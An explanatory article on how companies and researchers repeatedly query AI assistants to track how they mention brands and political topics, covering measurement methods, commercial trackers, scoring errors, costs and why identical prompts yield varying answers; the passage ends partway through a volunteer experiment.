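# Tracking over time what AI assistants say about companies and people

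## What is monitored and why one answer is not enough

Someone who asks ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude which running shoe to buy will usually get a short list of brands with a sentence or two about each. Companies, researchers and journalists have begun to ask these assistants such questions at regular intervals, store the answers and compare them over time. They ask about shoes, laptops and phone plans, and also about politicians, elections and abortion. Marketers call what they track "AI visibility". *Explaining AI visibility* (Rijo, 2026) describes the term as a vendor label for how often and how prominently AI answers name, cite or recommend a brand. Academic researchers call the practice longitudinal auditing or monitoring.

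### From the question to the answer

An assistant is a product with several parts, and the model, the trained neural network that writes the text, is only one of them. OpenAI's help pages describe much of how the rest of ChatGPT handles a question about shoes.

Which model answers a question depends on the user's account. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*, people on the free plan get a model named GPT-5.6 Luna. Eligible paying users who had left the menu on "Latest" moved to GPT-6 automatically as it rolled out. A user who reaches a usage limit may continue with another model. ChatGPT can also choose a model for each message, which engineers call routing. In a September 2025 statement reposted by Willison (2025), Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said that ChatGPT may switch models mid-conversation when the subject becomes sensitive or emotional.

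The model receives a system prompt, the provider's standing instructions, before the user's question. Anthropic's *System prompts* explains that the Claude apps start every conversation with one and that Anthropic edits it from time to time. These edits do not apply to the API, the interface through which software sends questions to the model. Anthropic publishes one version of the core prompt, which is used in some chats with web search turned off. It does not publish the versions used in chats with search turned on, which presumably produce many of the shoe recommendations.

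What an assistant remembers about a user can also change its answer. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, the things ChatGPT can draw on include past chats, saved memories, custom instructions, files and connected apps such as Gmail. ChatGPT can use these to rewrite a question before searching the web. In an example from OpenAI's *ChatGPT Search*, a vegan in San Francisco asks for nearby restaurants they would like, and ChatGPT may search for "good vegan restaurants San Francisco". Similarly, if a runner looking for shoes once mentioned having flat feet, ChatGPT may run a different search, find different pages and recommend different shoes.

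OpenAI's *Shopping with ChatGPT Search* lists several factors behind product answers: data such as prices and descriptions, other third-party content, OpenAI's safety standards and product policies, and the response the model generated before it considered any new search results. A brand can therefore lose its place in an answer because the web changed or because the model changed, even when the answer contains many fresh links.

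Finally, filters are programs that check the question or the answer and can block either. In late 2024, ChatGPT stopped with an error when it was about to write the name David Mayer, and a handful of other names caused the same error. Willison (2024) noted that the API was unaffected. OpenAI later said that one of its tools had flagged Mayer's name by mistake, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database.

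Providers change these parts separately. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record that on 10 January 2026 OpenAI shortened the time that GPT-5.2 Thinking spends reasoning before it answers. The company also accidentally shortened the "Extended" setting, which it restored on 4 February. On 22 January it gave GPT-5.2 Instant a more conversational default personality through the system prompt. On 13 February it retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT but made no change to the API. Someone who logged shoe answers through January and labelled each one "GPT-5.2" would have had no record of that month's changes.

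### What monitors write down

A run is one question submitted once, together with its answer. Here are ten invented runs of the shoe question, with four invented brands listed in the order each answer names them. In this example, the monitoring is for Arden.

| Run | Brands in order | Arden's position | Description of Arden |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Bexley, Arden, Corrin | 2 | positive |
| 2 | Arden, Bexley | 1 | positive |
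| 3 | Bexley, Corrin, Dunmore | – | – |
| 4 | Bexley, Arden, Dunmore | 2 | neutral |
| 5 | Corrin, Bexley, Arden | 3 | negative |
| 6 | Arden, Corrin, Bexley | 1 | positive |
| 7 | Bexley, Dunmore | – | – |
| 8 | Bexley, Corrin, Arden | 3 | neutral |
| 9 | Corrin, Bexley | – | – |
| 10 | none (general advice on fit) | – | – |

Arden's mention rate, the share of runs that name it, is 6 out of 10, or 60%. Its average position is (2 + 1 + 2 + 3 + 1 + 3) / 6 = 2.0. Share of voice is a company's mentions divided by the total mentions of the company and its competitors. Arden's competitors have 18 mentions, so its share is 6 / 24, or 25%. *Generative Engine Optimization at Scale* (Kumar, 2026) uses essentially the same definitions. Kumar works for Ranqo, a company that sells this kind of monitoring.

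Average position covers only the answers in which the brand appears, so it can improve when the brand is mentioned less often. Had runs 5 and 8 left Arden out, its average position would have improved from 2.0 to 1.5 while its mention rate fell to 40%. Share of voice can fall even when the brand appears just as often. If each of the nine answers that name brands had listed one more competitor, Arden's share would have dropped to 6 / 33, about 18%. Share of voice also depends on which names count as competitors. Kumar counts only those that recur or have a real web domain, so that a name the model made up once does not inflate the total.

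Sentiment is a label or score for how favourably an answer describes its subject. Kumar's score counts a positive mention as 1, a neutral one as 0.5 and a negative one as 0, and multiplies the average by 100. Arden has three positive mentions, two neutral and one negative, so its score is (3 + 1) / 6 × 100, or about 67. Two positive and four neutral mentions would give the same score, so Arden could not tell from the score alone that run 5 was negative.

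Some monitors therefore record the stated judgement, which is what the answer asserts, such as that Arden's shoes wear out quickly or that a senator voted for a bill. A judgement can be checked against the facts. *Per-Entity Bias Mapping for AI Visibility* (2026) illustrates the need for this with two hypothetical brands that both have a mention rate of 40%. The answers describe one brand mostly accurately but make many false or unsupported claims about the other.

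A refusal is a response that declines to answer the question. Run 10 is not a refusal, because it gives advice without naming a brand, and a monitor that counts it as one will misread both kinds of response. Refusals matter far more for questions about politics than for questions about shoes. In *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, Dai, Lurie and colleagues built a system called AI Watchman to track refusals across more than 400 social issues, because they argue that refusals reflect company policy and subtly shape public discourse. Many monitors also store the cited sources, the web pages an answer links to, because these can help explain why the answer named a brand.

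Researchers mostly use two measures to compare whole lists. One is Jaccard similarity, the number of items two lists share divided by the number of distinct items across both. Runs 1 and 4 share Bexley and Arden and contain four distinct brands in total, so their similarity is 2 / 4 = 0.5. Runs 1 and 5 contain the same three brands, so their similarity is 1, even though every brand is in a different position.

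Rank-biased overlap takes the order into account. It goes down both lists one place at a time, and at each depth *d* computes the agreement *A*, the number of brands that the two top-*d* lists share, divided by *d*. It then adds up the agreements with shrinking weights:

RBO = (1 − p) × (A₁ + p·A₂ + p²·A₃ + …)

A common choice for *p* is 0.9. The agreements for runs 1 and 4 are 1, 1 and 2/3, so their rank-biased overlap at this *p* is 0.1 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.54) = 0.244. For runs 1 and 5 the agreements are 0, 1/2 and 1, which gives 0.1 × (0 + 0.45 + 0.81) = 0.126. Runs 1 and 4 are therefore the closer pair by rank-biased overlap, while runs 1 and 5 are closer by Jaccard similarity.

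Those values look low because the calculation stops at the end of the lists. *Don't Measure Once* (Schulte, Bleeker and Kaufmann, 2026), a study of shoes and three other markets in Switzerland, uses the same rule and notes that two identical five-item lists score only about 0.41. For three items the maximum is 0.271, so the 0.244 above is close to full agreement. Scores can also differ substantially depending on how one handles items of equal rank, as *The Treatment of Ties in Rank-Biased Overlap* (Corsi and Urbano, 2024) shows. If an assistant writes "Arden and Bexley are both good choices", the two are tied, and software that records Arden as first and Bexley as second adds a ranking that the assistant did not give.

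### Who keeps such records

Marketing departments track AI answers because they have lost a source of data. Google's Search Console shows website owners how they fare in its search results. Schulte and colleagues observed in April 2026 that the providers of language models offered nothing equivalent, so firms had to ask the questions themselves or pay someone to ask. This may be changing. In *OpenAI testing business tools to track performance within ChatGPT*, Schwartz (2026) reported in November on what looked like a trial feature that lets businesses claim their entry in ChatGPT and see data on their performance.

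Other groups also monitor the assistants. The Australian consumer group CHOICE, in *Can you trust AI to recommend products?*, found chatbots recommending poorly performing appliances and potentially dangerous goods. Newsrooms test for accuracy. In 2025 the BBC gave four assistants its news content and found that 19% of the answers introduced factual errors. Election monitors worry that an assistant will give a wrong date or nudge voters towards a candidate, and McQue (2026), in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, reported both kinds of problem shortly before the US midterms. Academic auditors tend to study the providers' policies and how they slowly change.

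### Why someone has to be recording

The fullest case for continuous records comes from Metaxa and Engler (2026), in *We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information*, an article for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank. They argue that assistants have four properties that together defeat occasional study:

- Assistants are dynamic. Answers vary at random, the web pages behind them change, and providers do not always disclose adjustments to the model or the system prompt.
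- Their output is ephemeral. An AI-generated answer in Google's search results disappears when the user closes the page, and the chat histories that do survive are in the hands of the provider.
- The model is embedded in a larger system of filters, other software and hardware, so two services that advertise the same model can behave differently.
- Answers are personalized, increasingly so since OpenAI introduced ChatGPT's memory in 2024.

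They argue that nobody can therefore find out later how an assistant would have answered a question last month if nobody asked it then. A scholar who wants to know in 2027 whether chatbots misled voters in 2026 will have the evidence only if someone collected it in 2026.

A partial exception is that providers keep some old models available through the API, often as snapshots (dated versions meant to stay fixed), so a researcher can put a new question to one of them. But this recovers only the model, without the system prompt, filters, search results and memories that surrounded it at the time. It is therefore of little use for questions about shoes or candidates, where much of the answer may come from the web.

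The four properties do not support the conclusion equally. Two of them, that assistants are dynamic and their output is ephemeral, are reasons to record answers early and often. The other two, that assistants are embedded and personalized, mean that a monitor with a blank account may record answers no actual user received, and asking more often does not fix that. Metaxa also helped build AI Watchman, and the article asks for funding for this kind of work, but neither fact undermines the point that unrecorded answers are lost.

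How often assistants are questioned determines which changes can be detected. A one-time audit, such as the CHOICE test, shows how the assistants answered a set of questions in a single week. An audit repeated after some months can show that answers differ between two dates, but not when they changed or whether they changed and changed back in between. Continuous monitoring repeats the questions daily or weekly with no planned end. Metaxa and Engler give an example from September 2025, when Texas legislators were debating a bill on abortion medication. GPT-5's refusals on abortion prompts rose, then returned to their usual level a week later. An audit run for one week each quarter would probably have missed this. Metaxa and Engler caution that such data points cannot prove what caused the changes.

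Frequent checks alone are not enough either, because the same question can produce a different list a minute later. The marketing-research firm SparkToro found a less than 1-in-100 chance of getting the same list of brands twice, according to Search Engine Journal's *AI Recommendations Change With Nearly Every Query*. Metaxa and Engler recommend repeating each prompt 15 to 25 times for a reliable result. This quickly gets expensive, since asking three assistants 400 questions 20 times each means collecting 24,000 answers a week.

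### Chance, a changed service or a changed world

Suppose Arden appears in six of ten answers this week and three of ten next week. The drop could have three kinds of explanation.

The difference between the two weeks may be chance. If every answer in both weeks had the same 45% probability of naming Arden, the counts from two batches of ten would still differ by three or more about one time in four. The service may also have changed, for example through a new default model, an edited system prompt or a different search provider. Or the world may have changed, because Arden recalled a shoe or a widely read review put Bexley first, and the assistant found the new pages. These explanations can combine, and some events are hard to classify. If a search provider reorders its results while the pages themselves stay the same, the service has changed for Arden's purposes, even if OpenAI did nothing.

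Each explanation predicts a different pattern. Chance produces as much variation among runs on a single day as between days, and Schulte and colleagues tested for it by putting the same prompts to four assistants up to ten times in quick succession. A change to the service should tend to affect unrelated questions at one provider on the same date. News about Arden should change Arden's figures on several assistants at once, at least on those that search the web, without changing the figures for laptops. These are only rules of thumb. For example, the filter that stopped ChatGPT from writing "David Mayer" was a feature of the service, but it left nearly every other name unaffected.

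## How monitoring tools collect and score answers

Someone first chooses the prompts that a monitoring tool will send to assistants such as ChatGPT. The tool sends them, stores the answers, finds the names in them and scores how each answer treats those names. It then combines the scores into a figure, such as a percentage, and reports it to a marketing team. A decision at any of these steps can change the figure even if the assistants' answers stay the same.

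Ranqo has published an unusually full account of its procedure. Kumar, who wrote it, co-founded and partly owns the company, which has not released its database or analysis code.

### Choosing the questions

Ranqo sorts prompts into six categories, which Kumar illustrates with running shoes.

| Category | Example | Names a brand? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Discovery | good running shoes for beginners | no |
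| Problem and solution | shoes for flat feet | no |
| Use case | best shoes for trail running | no |
| Expert | does a carbon plate actually make me faster | no |
| Comparison | Hoka or Asics for a marathon | usually |
| Brand research | is Nike a good running brand | always |

A question that names a brand almost always gets an answer that names it too. On average, Ranqo's brands appeared in 97% of answers to brand-research prompts and 23% of answers to discovery prompts. A mention rate therefore depends heavily on the share of prompts that name the brand. Suppose Arden, the invented shoe brand, appears in 20% of answers to unbranded prompts and in every answer to a branded one. Its mention rate is 28% if 10 of its 100 prompts are branded, and 44% if 30 are. For this reason, Ranqo leaves brand names out of its starting set of prompts, and customers have to opt in to branded ones.

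Ranqo uses Claude Sonnet, a model from Anthropic, to write its prompts based on the brand's category, keywords and location, along with 30 days of market research. This is cheap and produces a wide range of questions, but customers may never have asked them. Claude is also one of the five assistants that Ranqo monitors, so it answers questions that a Claude model wrote.

Other trackers start from records of what people typed. According to Bek's *Ahrefs Brand Radar Methodology*, Ahrefs, a search-marketing company, takes questions from Google's "People Also Ask" box and its own keyword database, then adds related sub-questions that a full answer would need to cover. Semrush, a competitor, uses clickstream data (records of what people do online), removes duplicates and simplifies the phrasing. By contrast, Adthena submits each customer's prompt exactly as written, according to its *How Our AI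 Search Engine Data Is Collected*.

Google searches are only a stand-in for what people ask an assistant. Ahrefs weights mentions by Google search volume to produce what it calls estimated impressions, but Bek says the company claims no validated link between the two. The marketing agency Seer Interactive has observed how people use assistants. Between its July 2025 and June 2026 studies, the share of prompts that looked like keyword searches fell from 18% to 3%, and the number of personal details per prompt rose from 0.36 to 1.24. The agency ran only seven studies and calls the data messy.

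If habits are changing that fast, a fixed prompt set will resemble real questions less and less, but replacing the prompts breaks the time series. Kumar concedes that changes in the prompt set may explain part of a decline that Ranqo recorded on ChatGPT and Perplexity. To update its questions, a monitor can run the old and new sets side by side for a few weeks and report their results separately.

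### Four ways to collect answers

Ranqo sends its prompts through the official APIs of ChatGPT, Gemini, Perplexity, Claude and Grok. APIs are fast and stable, and providers support their use by software, but searching the web costs extra. Gemini, Perplexity and Grok search for every prompt. To save money, Ranqo has ChatGPT and Claude search only once a week for each brand. Between those searches, they answer from what the model learned in training, which matters when reading Ranqo's charts.

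If ChatGPT named Arden in 60% of answers with search and 30% without, a daily chart of Arden's mention rate would jump to 60% once a week and drop back the next day, although nothing about ChatGPT or Arden had changed. A daily chart therefore needs to show the two kinds of answer separately. Kumar sensibly plans to use the contrast between them to study how much of a brand's visibility comes from search.

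Many commercial trackers use browser automation instead. Peec AI's software opens each assistant's website and enters the prompt as a logged-out visitor. On most platforms, the provider's system then picks the model and determines whether to search. This method captures parts of the page that an API does not return, such as panels of sources and shopping results. It also captures ads, which ChatGPT now shows in some answers. Peec AI records these separately so that a competitor's ad does not count as a recommendation.

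*How AI Visibility Tools Actually Collect Data* (Yesilyurt, 2026) describes browser automation as slower, more expensive and harder to run at scale than API calls, but closer to what buyers see. The guide recommends Peec AI throughout, so it is not neutral. Profound, another large tracker, argues more strongly against APIs in its marketing, saying they return outdated information because the model has no information from after its training ended. That is true of an API call without web search, but Ranqo's calls to Gemini, Perplexity and Grok always include web search. A logged-out browser also has limits, because it has no paid plan, saved memories or past chats and so shows what someone new to the service would see.

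Volunteers can fill some of that gap by asking the questions from their own accounts, so that the answers reflect real subscriptions and histories. Few will paste in the same 50 questions every morning for a year, so volunteers are more practical for occasional checks. Yesilyurt suggests that customers run five prompts by hand, five times each, and see whether the vendor's dashboard shows roughly the same brands in roughly the same order.

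The remaining source is panels, groups of people whose conversations a data company records. Profound gets hundreds of millions of conversations a month from outside data providers. These show what people ask, but they are much less useful for tracking answers, because people in a panel rarely ask the same question in the same words. A change from one month to the next may only mean that they asked about something else. Profound uses the conversations to study which topics people raise, and sends its own fixed prompts to measure the answers.

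### What to store

For each run, Ranqo records whether the answer names the brand, in what position, and with what sentiment, along with the passages that support the sentiment label. It also records the competitors named and every web address cited. ReddGrow, a smaller tracker, lists fields that include the full text of the answer, the country and the time, but not the model version or whether the assistant searched the web.

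Both omissions matter later. Martinez (2026), in *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines*, a survey of 45 studies, recommends keeping the search status, location and account type with each raw answer. Martinez explains why with a simple piece of probability. An assistant can cite a page only if it searches, finds the page and then chooses to cite it, so the overall chance of a citation is the product of three probabilities:

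P(cited) = P(search) × P(found, given a search) × P(cited, given that it was found)

In the study by Schulte and colleagues, ChatGPT did not search in 57.8% of runs. Suppose it cites Arden's website in half of the runs in which it does search. A dashboard that counts only answers with a search will show 50%, while the rate over all runs is about 21%. If OpenAI then adjusted ChatGPT to search in 80% of runs, the overall rate would rise to 40%. Without a record of which runs included a search, Arden's marketers might wrongly credit the rise to their new web pages.

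Monitoring tools also need to record failed requests. When a query fails, Ranqo repeats the previous value and flags it, so that a technical fault does not look like a loss of visibility. An outage therefore appears as a flat line, and any real change during it shows up late. Martinez would count errors as a separate type of outcome. A gap in the chart would probably represent a failed query more accurately than a repeated value.

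### How five assistants become one number

Ranqo's headline figure is a weighted average of a brand's mention rates on the five assistants. The weights are 0.3 for ChatGPT, 0.2 each for Gemini, Perplexity and Claude, and 0.1 for Grok. Here are invented mention rates for Arden and its rival Bexley.

| Assistant | Ranqo's weight | Arden | Bexley |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ChatGPT | 0.3 | 80% | 40% |
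| Gemini | 0.2 | 40% | 50% |
| Perplexity | 0.2 | 40% | 50% |
| Claude | 0.2 | 40% | 50% |
| Grok | 0.1 | 30% | 50% |
| **Ranqo's weighting** | | **51%** | **47%** |
| **Equal weighting** | | **46%** | **48%** |

Arden leads under Ranqo's weights because it does well on ChatGPT, but Bexley leads if every assistant counts the same. Both results are valid because the two averages measure different things.

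The weights can also create a trend even if every answer stays the same. Some Ranqo plans cover fewer than five assistants, and Ranqo rescales the remaining weights to add up to 1. On a plan with only ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity, Arden's figure would be (24 + 8 + 8) / 0.7, or about 57%. If Arden upgraded to all five assistants, the figure would fall to 51%.

Martinez argues that a combined score is defensible only when its weights match an explicit objective. A shoe company could reasonably weight each assistant by the share of the company's customers who use it. Kumar does not explain where Ranqo's weights come from but does publish them, so a customer can undo the average and apply different weights. Other scores combine different quantities. Promptmonitor's *Metrics Overview* gives a weight of 0.8 to the share of answers that name the brand and 0.2 to the share of AI models that named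 it. Semrush combines the number of topics in which a brand appears with how often it appears within them, but does not give the formula.

Trackers can also use the same word for different calculations. Arden's ten runs in the earlier example contained three positive mentions, two neutral and one negative, for a sentiment score of 67 under Ranqo's formula. Profound divides positive mentions by all sentiment occurrences, but its worked example contains no neutral mentions, so it doesn't show whether they count as occurrences. Arden would score 75 if they don't and 50 if they do. Definitions of "visibility" vary too. Profound's glossary and *Answer Engine Insights Overview* define it as the share of answers that include the brand, but Profound's *Platform User Guide* calls the visibility score a "weighted metric" that combines citations, prompt volume and presence. Adobe's *Brand Visibility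 Overview* uses the percentage of prompts, not answers, that mention the brand. If one mention is enough for a prompt to count, Arden's ten runs of a single prompt would give it a score of 100% by Adobe's measure and 60% by the one in Profound's glossary.

### What the large trackers disclose

The four large trackers all explain roughly where their prompts come from and how they collect answers. They disclose much less about scoring.

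| Tracker | Prompts | Frequency | Collection | Missing from its account of the method |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Profound | inferred from its own dataset or added by the customer; separate prompts for sentiment | once a day per model | consumer products | how its software finds names; error rates |
| Peec AI | set up by the customer | once a day per model | automated browser, logged out | error rates |
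| Ahrefs | Google questions and keywords; customers can add their own | monthly for chatbots; up to daily for customers' own prompts | free web interfaces | runs per prompt; error rates |
| Semrush | clickstream and Google keywords; customers can add their own | daily for customers' own prompts; unclear for its main database | "real requests", no APIs | runs per prompt; score formula; error rates |

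At one run a day, a customer of Profound or Peec AI would need two to four weeks to collect enough answers from one assistant to reach the 15 to 25 per prompt that Metaxa and Engler recommend. By then the assistant may have changed. Trackers compensate by pooling answers to many prompts. A customer with 200 prompts gets 200 answers a day from each assistant, which makes the overall mention rate steadier but does little to help a customer who wants to know about one question.

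OtterlyAI, one of the smaller companies, warns customers that with weekly checks, results for a single prompt can swing more and it's impossible to tell on which day a change happened. Scrunch collects answers daily for a prompt's first 14 days and then changes the schedule. If a chart becomes more jagged or smoother after two weeks, the only cause may therefore be a change in the number of answers behind each point.

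Ahrefs covers about 14.5 million ChatGPT queries a month. Bek says Ahrefs' chatbot reports use a 90-day window "for stability and consistency", which suits broad comparisons between brands but makes it hard to date a sudden change. Semrush says its database of 289 million prompts is updated daily on a rolling basis, but further down the same page it says the updates are monthly. Both could be true if Semrush refreshes a different part each day, but a customer still can't tell how old a particular answer is.

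Profound measures sentiment with separate prompts, which it generates automatically in the form "Evaluate [your brand] on [topic]". Its sentiment score therefore describes how an assistant assesses a brand when asked to assess it. Someone who asks for good running shoes may get quite a different description of Arden, or none.

Yesilyurt lists seven things that a vendor should be willing to state in writing, including the model version, the number of runs, the method for detecting a mention and whether customers can export the raw data. The export is arguably the most valuable, because customers can use the raw answers to check nearly everything else. Profound and Peec AI both offer raw data exports.

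### Errors in finding names and judging tone

To count mentions, software first has to recognize a name. Ahrefs looks for the exact characters of a search term, so it misses abbreviations and misspellings unless the user searches for those too. It also picks up ordinary words that match a company's name. For example, Ranqo studied ten makers of customer-management software, including Close, Copper and Capsule. An answer that promises to help a sales team "close more deals" contains the word "close" without mentioning the company.

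Merging variants of a name reduces missed mentions but requires judgement. Detailed's *AI Search Response Consistency*, a small monitor run by an Ahrefs employee, counts "HubSpot" and "HubSpot CRM" as one brand. The employee approves each merger by hand and keeps the Nike Fundamental weighted rope separate from the Nike Fundamental jump rope because they are different products. Semrush uses software that considers context, and says it can tell Tesla the carmaker from Nikola Tesla the scientist and from the Belgrade airport named after him. Distinguishing such names is important, but this example doesn't show how often the software gets them wrong.

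Even a tool that finds every company name correctly needs a rule for which mentions to count. Detailed ignores a brand that shares a sentence with other companies, because its aim is to count separate recommendations. For the answer "Arden and Bexley are both good choices", Detailed would record no mentions and a string match would record two.

Sentiment is harder to score, and trackers commonly use another language model to do it. Profound explains that "high cost" lowers a brand's score, which seems reasonable for a phone plan but less clearly so for a luxury watch. The scoring model may also label the same passage differently each time. Detailed has OpenAI's GPT 5.2 score each passage three times and averages the results, which reduces random disagreement but doesn't correct mistakes the model makes every time.

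Kumar found sentiment much less stable than mentions, and acknowledges that the instability reflects both real variation in the answers and classifier errors. Ranqo has not separated the two, but could start by scoring each answer in a stored sample several times. Because the text would be the same each time, any differences in score would come from the classifier.

Published measurements of these errors are scarce. None of the four large trackers includes an error rate when describing its method. Martinez cites one check, in which Xu and colleagues found an automatic verifier 95.6% accurate when compared with human judgements. But that verifier tested whether web pages supported an assistant's claims, which is a different task from labelling sentiment. Overall accuracy can also mislead when one label is rare. If 5% of mentions are negative, a scorer that never uses the label "negative" can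 be 95% accurate while missing every negative mention. Martinez therefore asks researchers to check a sample by hand and report sensitivity (the share of true cases the scorer catches) and specificity (the share of other cases it correctly rules out).

### When the scorer changes

With those two figures it is possible to work out how a scorer distorts a time series. Let *m* be the true mention rate, *s* the scorer's sensitivity and *f* the share of other answers that it counts by mistake, which is 1 minus the specificity. Then:

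measured rate = s × m + f × (1 − m)

Suppose Arden's true mention rate is 60%, and the scorer catches 90% of real mentions and wrongly counts 5% of the other answers. The measured rate is 54% + 2%, or 56%. If the true rate falls to 50%, the measured rate falls to 47.5%. The measured drop is 8.5 points instead of 10, but it is still visible, and if the true rate had stayed the same, the measured rate would have too.

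Suppose that Arden's true rate stays at 60% and the vendor installs a better scorer, which detects 98% of real mentions. The measured rate rises from 56% to about 61%. The new figure is more accurate, but the rise of nearly five points comes entirely from the change of scorer. Sentiment scores can shift even more. If a new scorer classifies Arden's two neutral mentions as positive, Arden's sentiment score under Ranqo's formula rises from 67 to 83.

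Vendors change their scorers. Semrush says that its extraction technology is "continuously improving", which helps anyone who wants today's figure but makes it harder to compare with last year's. Semrush does not explain whether it applies each improvement to old answers. A vendor that uses a model through an API also risks the provider updating the model without the vendor's involvement.

To keep scores comparable over time, a monitor can store every raw answer and score the whole archive with one fixed scorer. Before switching to a better scorer, the monitor runs it over all the old answers and compares the two sets of scores. Both scorers read the same text, so any difference comes from the scorers. A scoring model whose files the monitor holds is safer than one behind an API, because nobody else can alter or retire it. Rescoring changes figures that customers have already seen, and Yesilyurt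 treats unexplained changes to historical data as a warning sign, so the monitor should add a dated note to the chart explaining the change.

Even a fixed scorer may start to score neutral recommendations as positive if, for example, a provider gives its assistant a warmer style. Someone therefore has to keep checking fresh samples by hand, ideally without knowing the date of each answer.

### Cost and permission to collect

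Asking the same questions repeatedly costs money. In *I Compared Prompt Tracking Prices Across 8 AI Visibility Tools*, Allsopp found prices from about 1.25 to 4 cents per answer. Allsopp works for Ahrefs, which was cheapest in four of six comparisons. Tracking 50 prompts daily on three assistants cost $90 a month with Ahrefs, $95 with Peec AI and $399 with Profound. At 1.25 to 4 cents each, a research group needing 24,000 answers a week would pay roughly $16,000 to $50,000 a year.

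Peec AI charges a third as much for weekly tracking as for daily tracking, but weekly tracking collects only about a seventh as many answers, so each answer costs more. Customers also cannot save money by pausing tracking and filling in the gap later, because Peec AI cannot recover answers it did not collect.

Access is less predictable than cost. A provider whose terms of service forbid automated collection can block the software or close the accounts behind it. Sacra's investor research piece *Platform Blocking Threatens Profound's Value* points out that Profound does not control the data its business depends on. A provider could also compete with the trackers by selling its own figures on brands, and OpenAI already appears to be testing something similar. Collection through official APIs is less likely to be blocked, which is one reason to keep using them alongside the web interface.

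Academic researchers have fewer resources for a legal dispute. Metaxa and Engler think the more adversarial AI companies could use legal action to deter public-interest studies, as social media companies have. They want legislators to create a safe harbour, a rule that protects specified conduct from legal liability, for audits, continuous monitoring and studies of users. They also want universities to be ready to defend these researchers and providers to offer them cheaper access. Cheaper access would reduce researchers' expenses but leave them dependent on the companies they study. The safe harbour matters more for browser automation, where researchers may have to collect answers that the provider does not want recorded.

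## Experiments that ask the same question again

The only way to learn how much an assistant's answers vary by chance is to ask it the same question many times, close together, and compare the replies. Rand Fishkin, co-founder of SparkToro, organized such an experiment with 600 volunteers in late 2025 because he worried that marketers were paying to track meaningless numbers. He presents the results in a recorded talk, SparkToro's *Office Hours* (2026). *Ask Again* (Busch-Geertsema, Selby and Vollmer, 2026) used software instead of volunteers to collect 60,000 answers in three days. Both teams found that lists of brands change from one run to the next, but they disagree about whether it means anything for a brand to come first.

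### Why identical questions get different answers

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it gives every possible next token a score. Software converts the scores into probabilities and draws a token at random, so that likelier tokens come up more often. The conversion depends on a setting called the temperature, *T*. Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, give the formula, in which *yᵢ* is the score of token *i*:

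P(i) = e^(yᵢ/T) / (e^(y₁/T) + e^(y₂/T) + …)

Suppose a model that is about to recommend a shoe has three candidates for the next word: Arden with a score of 2.0, Bexley with 1.5 and Corrin with 0.5. At temperature 1, it picks them 55%, 33% and 12% of the time. At temperature 0.2, it picks Arden 92% of the time, Bexley 8% and Corrin almost never. *Characterizing Web Search in the Age of Generative AI* (Kirsten, Grosse Perdekamp and colleagues, 2025) lists a default temperature of 1.0 for Gemini and for GPT-4o with a search tool, and 0.2 for Perplexity's Sonar. The model writes the rest of the answer to follow from the name it picked, so one early pick can change the whole list.

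At temperature zero the formula would divide by zero, so the software skips the draw and takes the token with the highest score. The same question should then get the same answer every time, but often it doesn't. Atil and colleagues gave five models eight sets of multiple-choice questions, ten times each, at temperature zero and with a fixed random seed. On some sets, a model's accuracy differed by 5 to 15% between its best and worst runs. GPT-4o chose the same option in all ten runs for only half of the college mathematics questions, and it didn't write the same text all ten times for any of them. On an easier task, deciding whether a path ends where it started, it chose the same option in all ten runs for 99.6% of questions but used the same wording for only 46%. These are old models, but the wording of newer models' answers also varies more than their content.

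In 2023 nobody was sure why this happened. *An Empirical Study of the Non-determinism of ChatGPT in Code Generation* (2023) listed rounding, unreliable graphics chips and the internal design of the model as competing hypotheses. Researchers at Thinking Machines, an AI lab, published a more convincing explanation in September 2025. The main reason, they wrote, is that "the load (and thus batch-size) nondeterministically varies" (quoted in Willison, 2025).

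Computers round, so the order in which they add numbers can affect the total. On a machine that keeps three digits, 100 + 0.4 comes to 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. If the machine adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and the total rounds to 101. A provider's servers process many users' requests together in batches, whose size depends on how busy the service is. The software splits up its additions differently for different batch sizes, so the scores for a question about shoes depend very slightly on how many other people are using the service at that moment.

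This usually has no effect, because the best token leads by much more than a rounding error. But when two tokens are almost tied, rounding can decide between them, and every later token depends on that choice. *M-GATE* (2026), a test of grammar and translation, makes the same point and adds that the effect is largest for reasoning models, because a small early difference can grow over the many intermediate steps they write.

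Thinking Machines got 80 different outputs from 1,000 identical runs, according to Morph's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2026). All of the outputs matched when the arithmetic did not depend on the batch. Consistent with this, Atil and colleagues had already found that a small Llama model gave identical results every time when they ran it on their own machines without the usual speed optimizations. Providers could do the same, but their models would run more slowly. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports a slowdown of 61.5% for the Thinking Machines version and about 34% for LMSYS's own.

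Even if temperature zero did make answers repeatable, it would be a poor setting for a monitor. In the example above, the model would pick Arden every time at temperature zero, while users at temperature 1 would see Arden picked 55% of the time. If an update then raised Bexley's score from 1.5 to 2.1, the monitor would record Arden's share falling from 100% to 0%, while users would see it fall from 55% to 43%. The setting is also often unavailable. The websites of ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity do not offer it, and *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) notes that GPT-5 does not offer it through the API.

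Answers also vary for reasons outside the model. When a question is repeated, the assistant may send it to a different model, skip the web search it ran the first time, search with different words, or get different pages back for the same words. Martinez points out that setting the temperature to zero does not hold constant the search index or what the assistant retrieves from it.

### Six hundred volunteers

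Fishkin ran his experiment with Patrick O'Donnell, a co-founder of Gumshoe, which sells AI tracking. The volunteers pasted 12 prompts, word for word, into ChatGPT, Claude and Google's AI search, and submitted the answers through online forms. One prompt was a request for the best chef's knives under $300 for a home cook. Others were about cancer hospitals, science-fiction novels, cloud computing for startups and Volvo dealerships in Los Angeles. The team collected 2,961 answers, an average of 82 for each prompt on each assistant. A colleague of Fishkin's then standardized the names, so that "Victorinox Pro" and "Victorinox Fibrox Pro" counted as the same knife.

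The odds of getting the same list of brands twice were below 1 in 100, and the odds of getting it in the same order were below 1 in 1,000. For Google's AI Mode, Fishkin puts the odds at 1 in 124 and 1 in 1,429. He tells marketers to bring these numbers to any meeting where someone wants to track "AI rankings".

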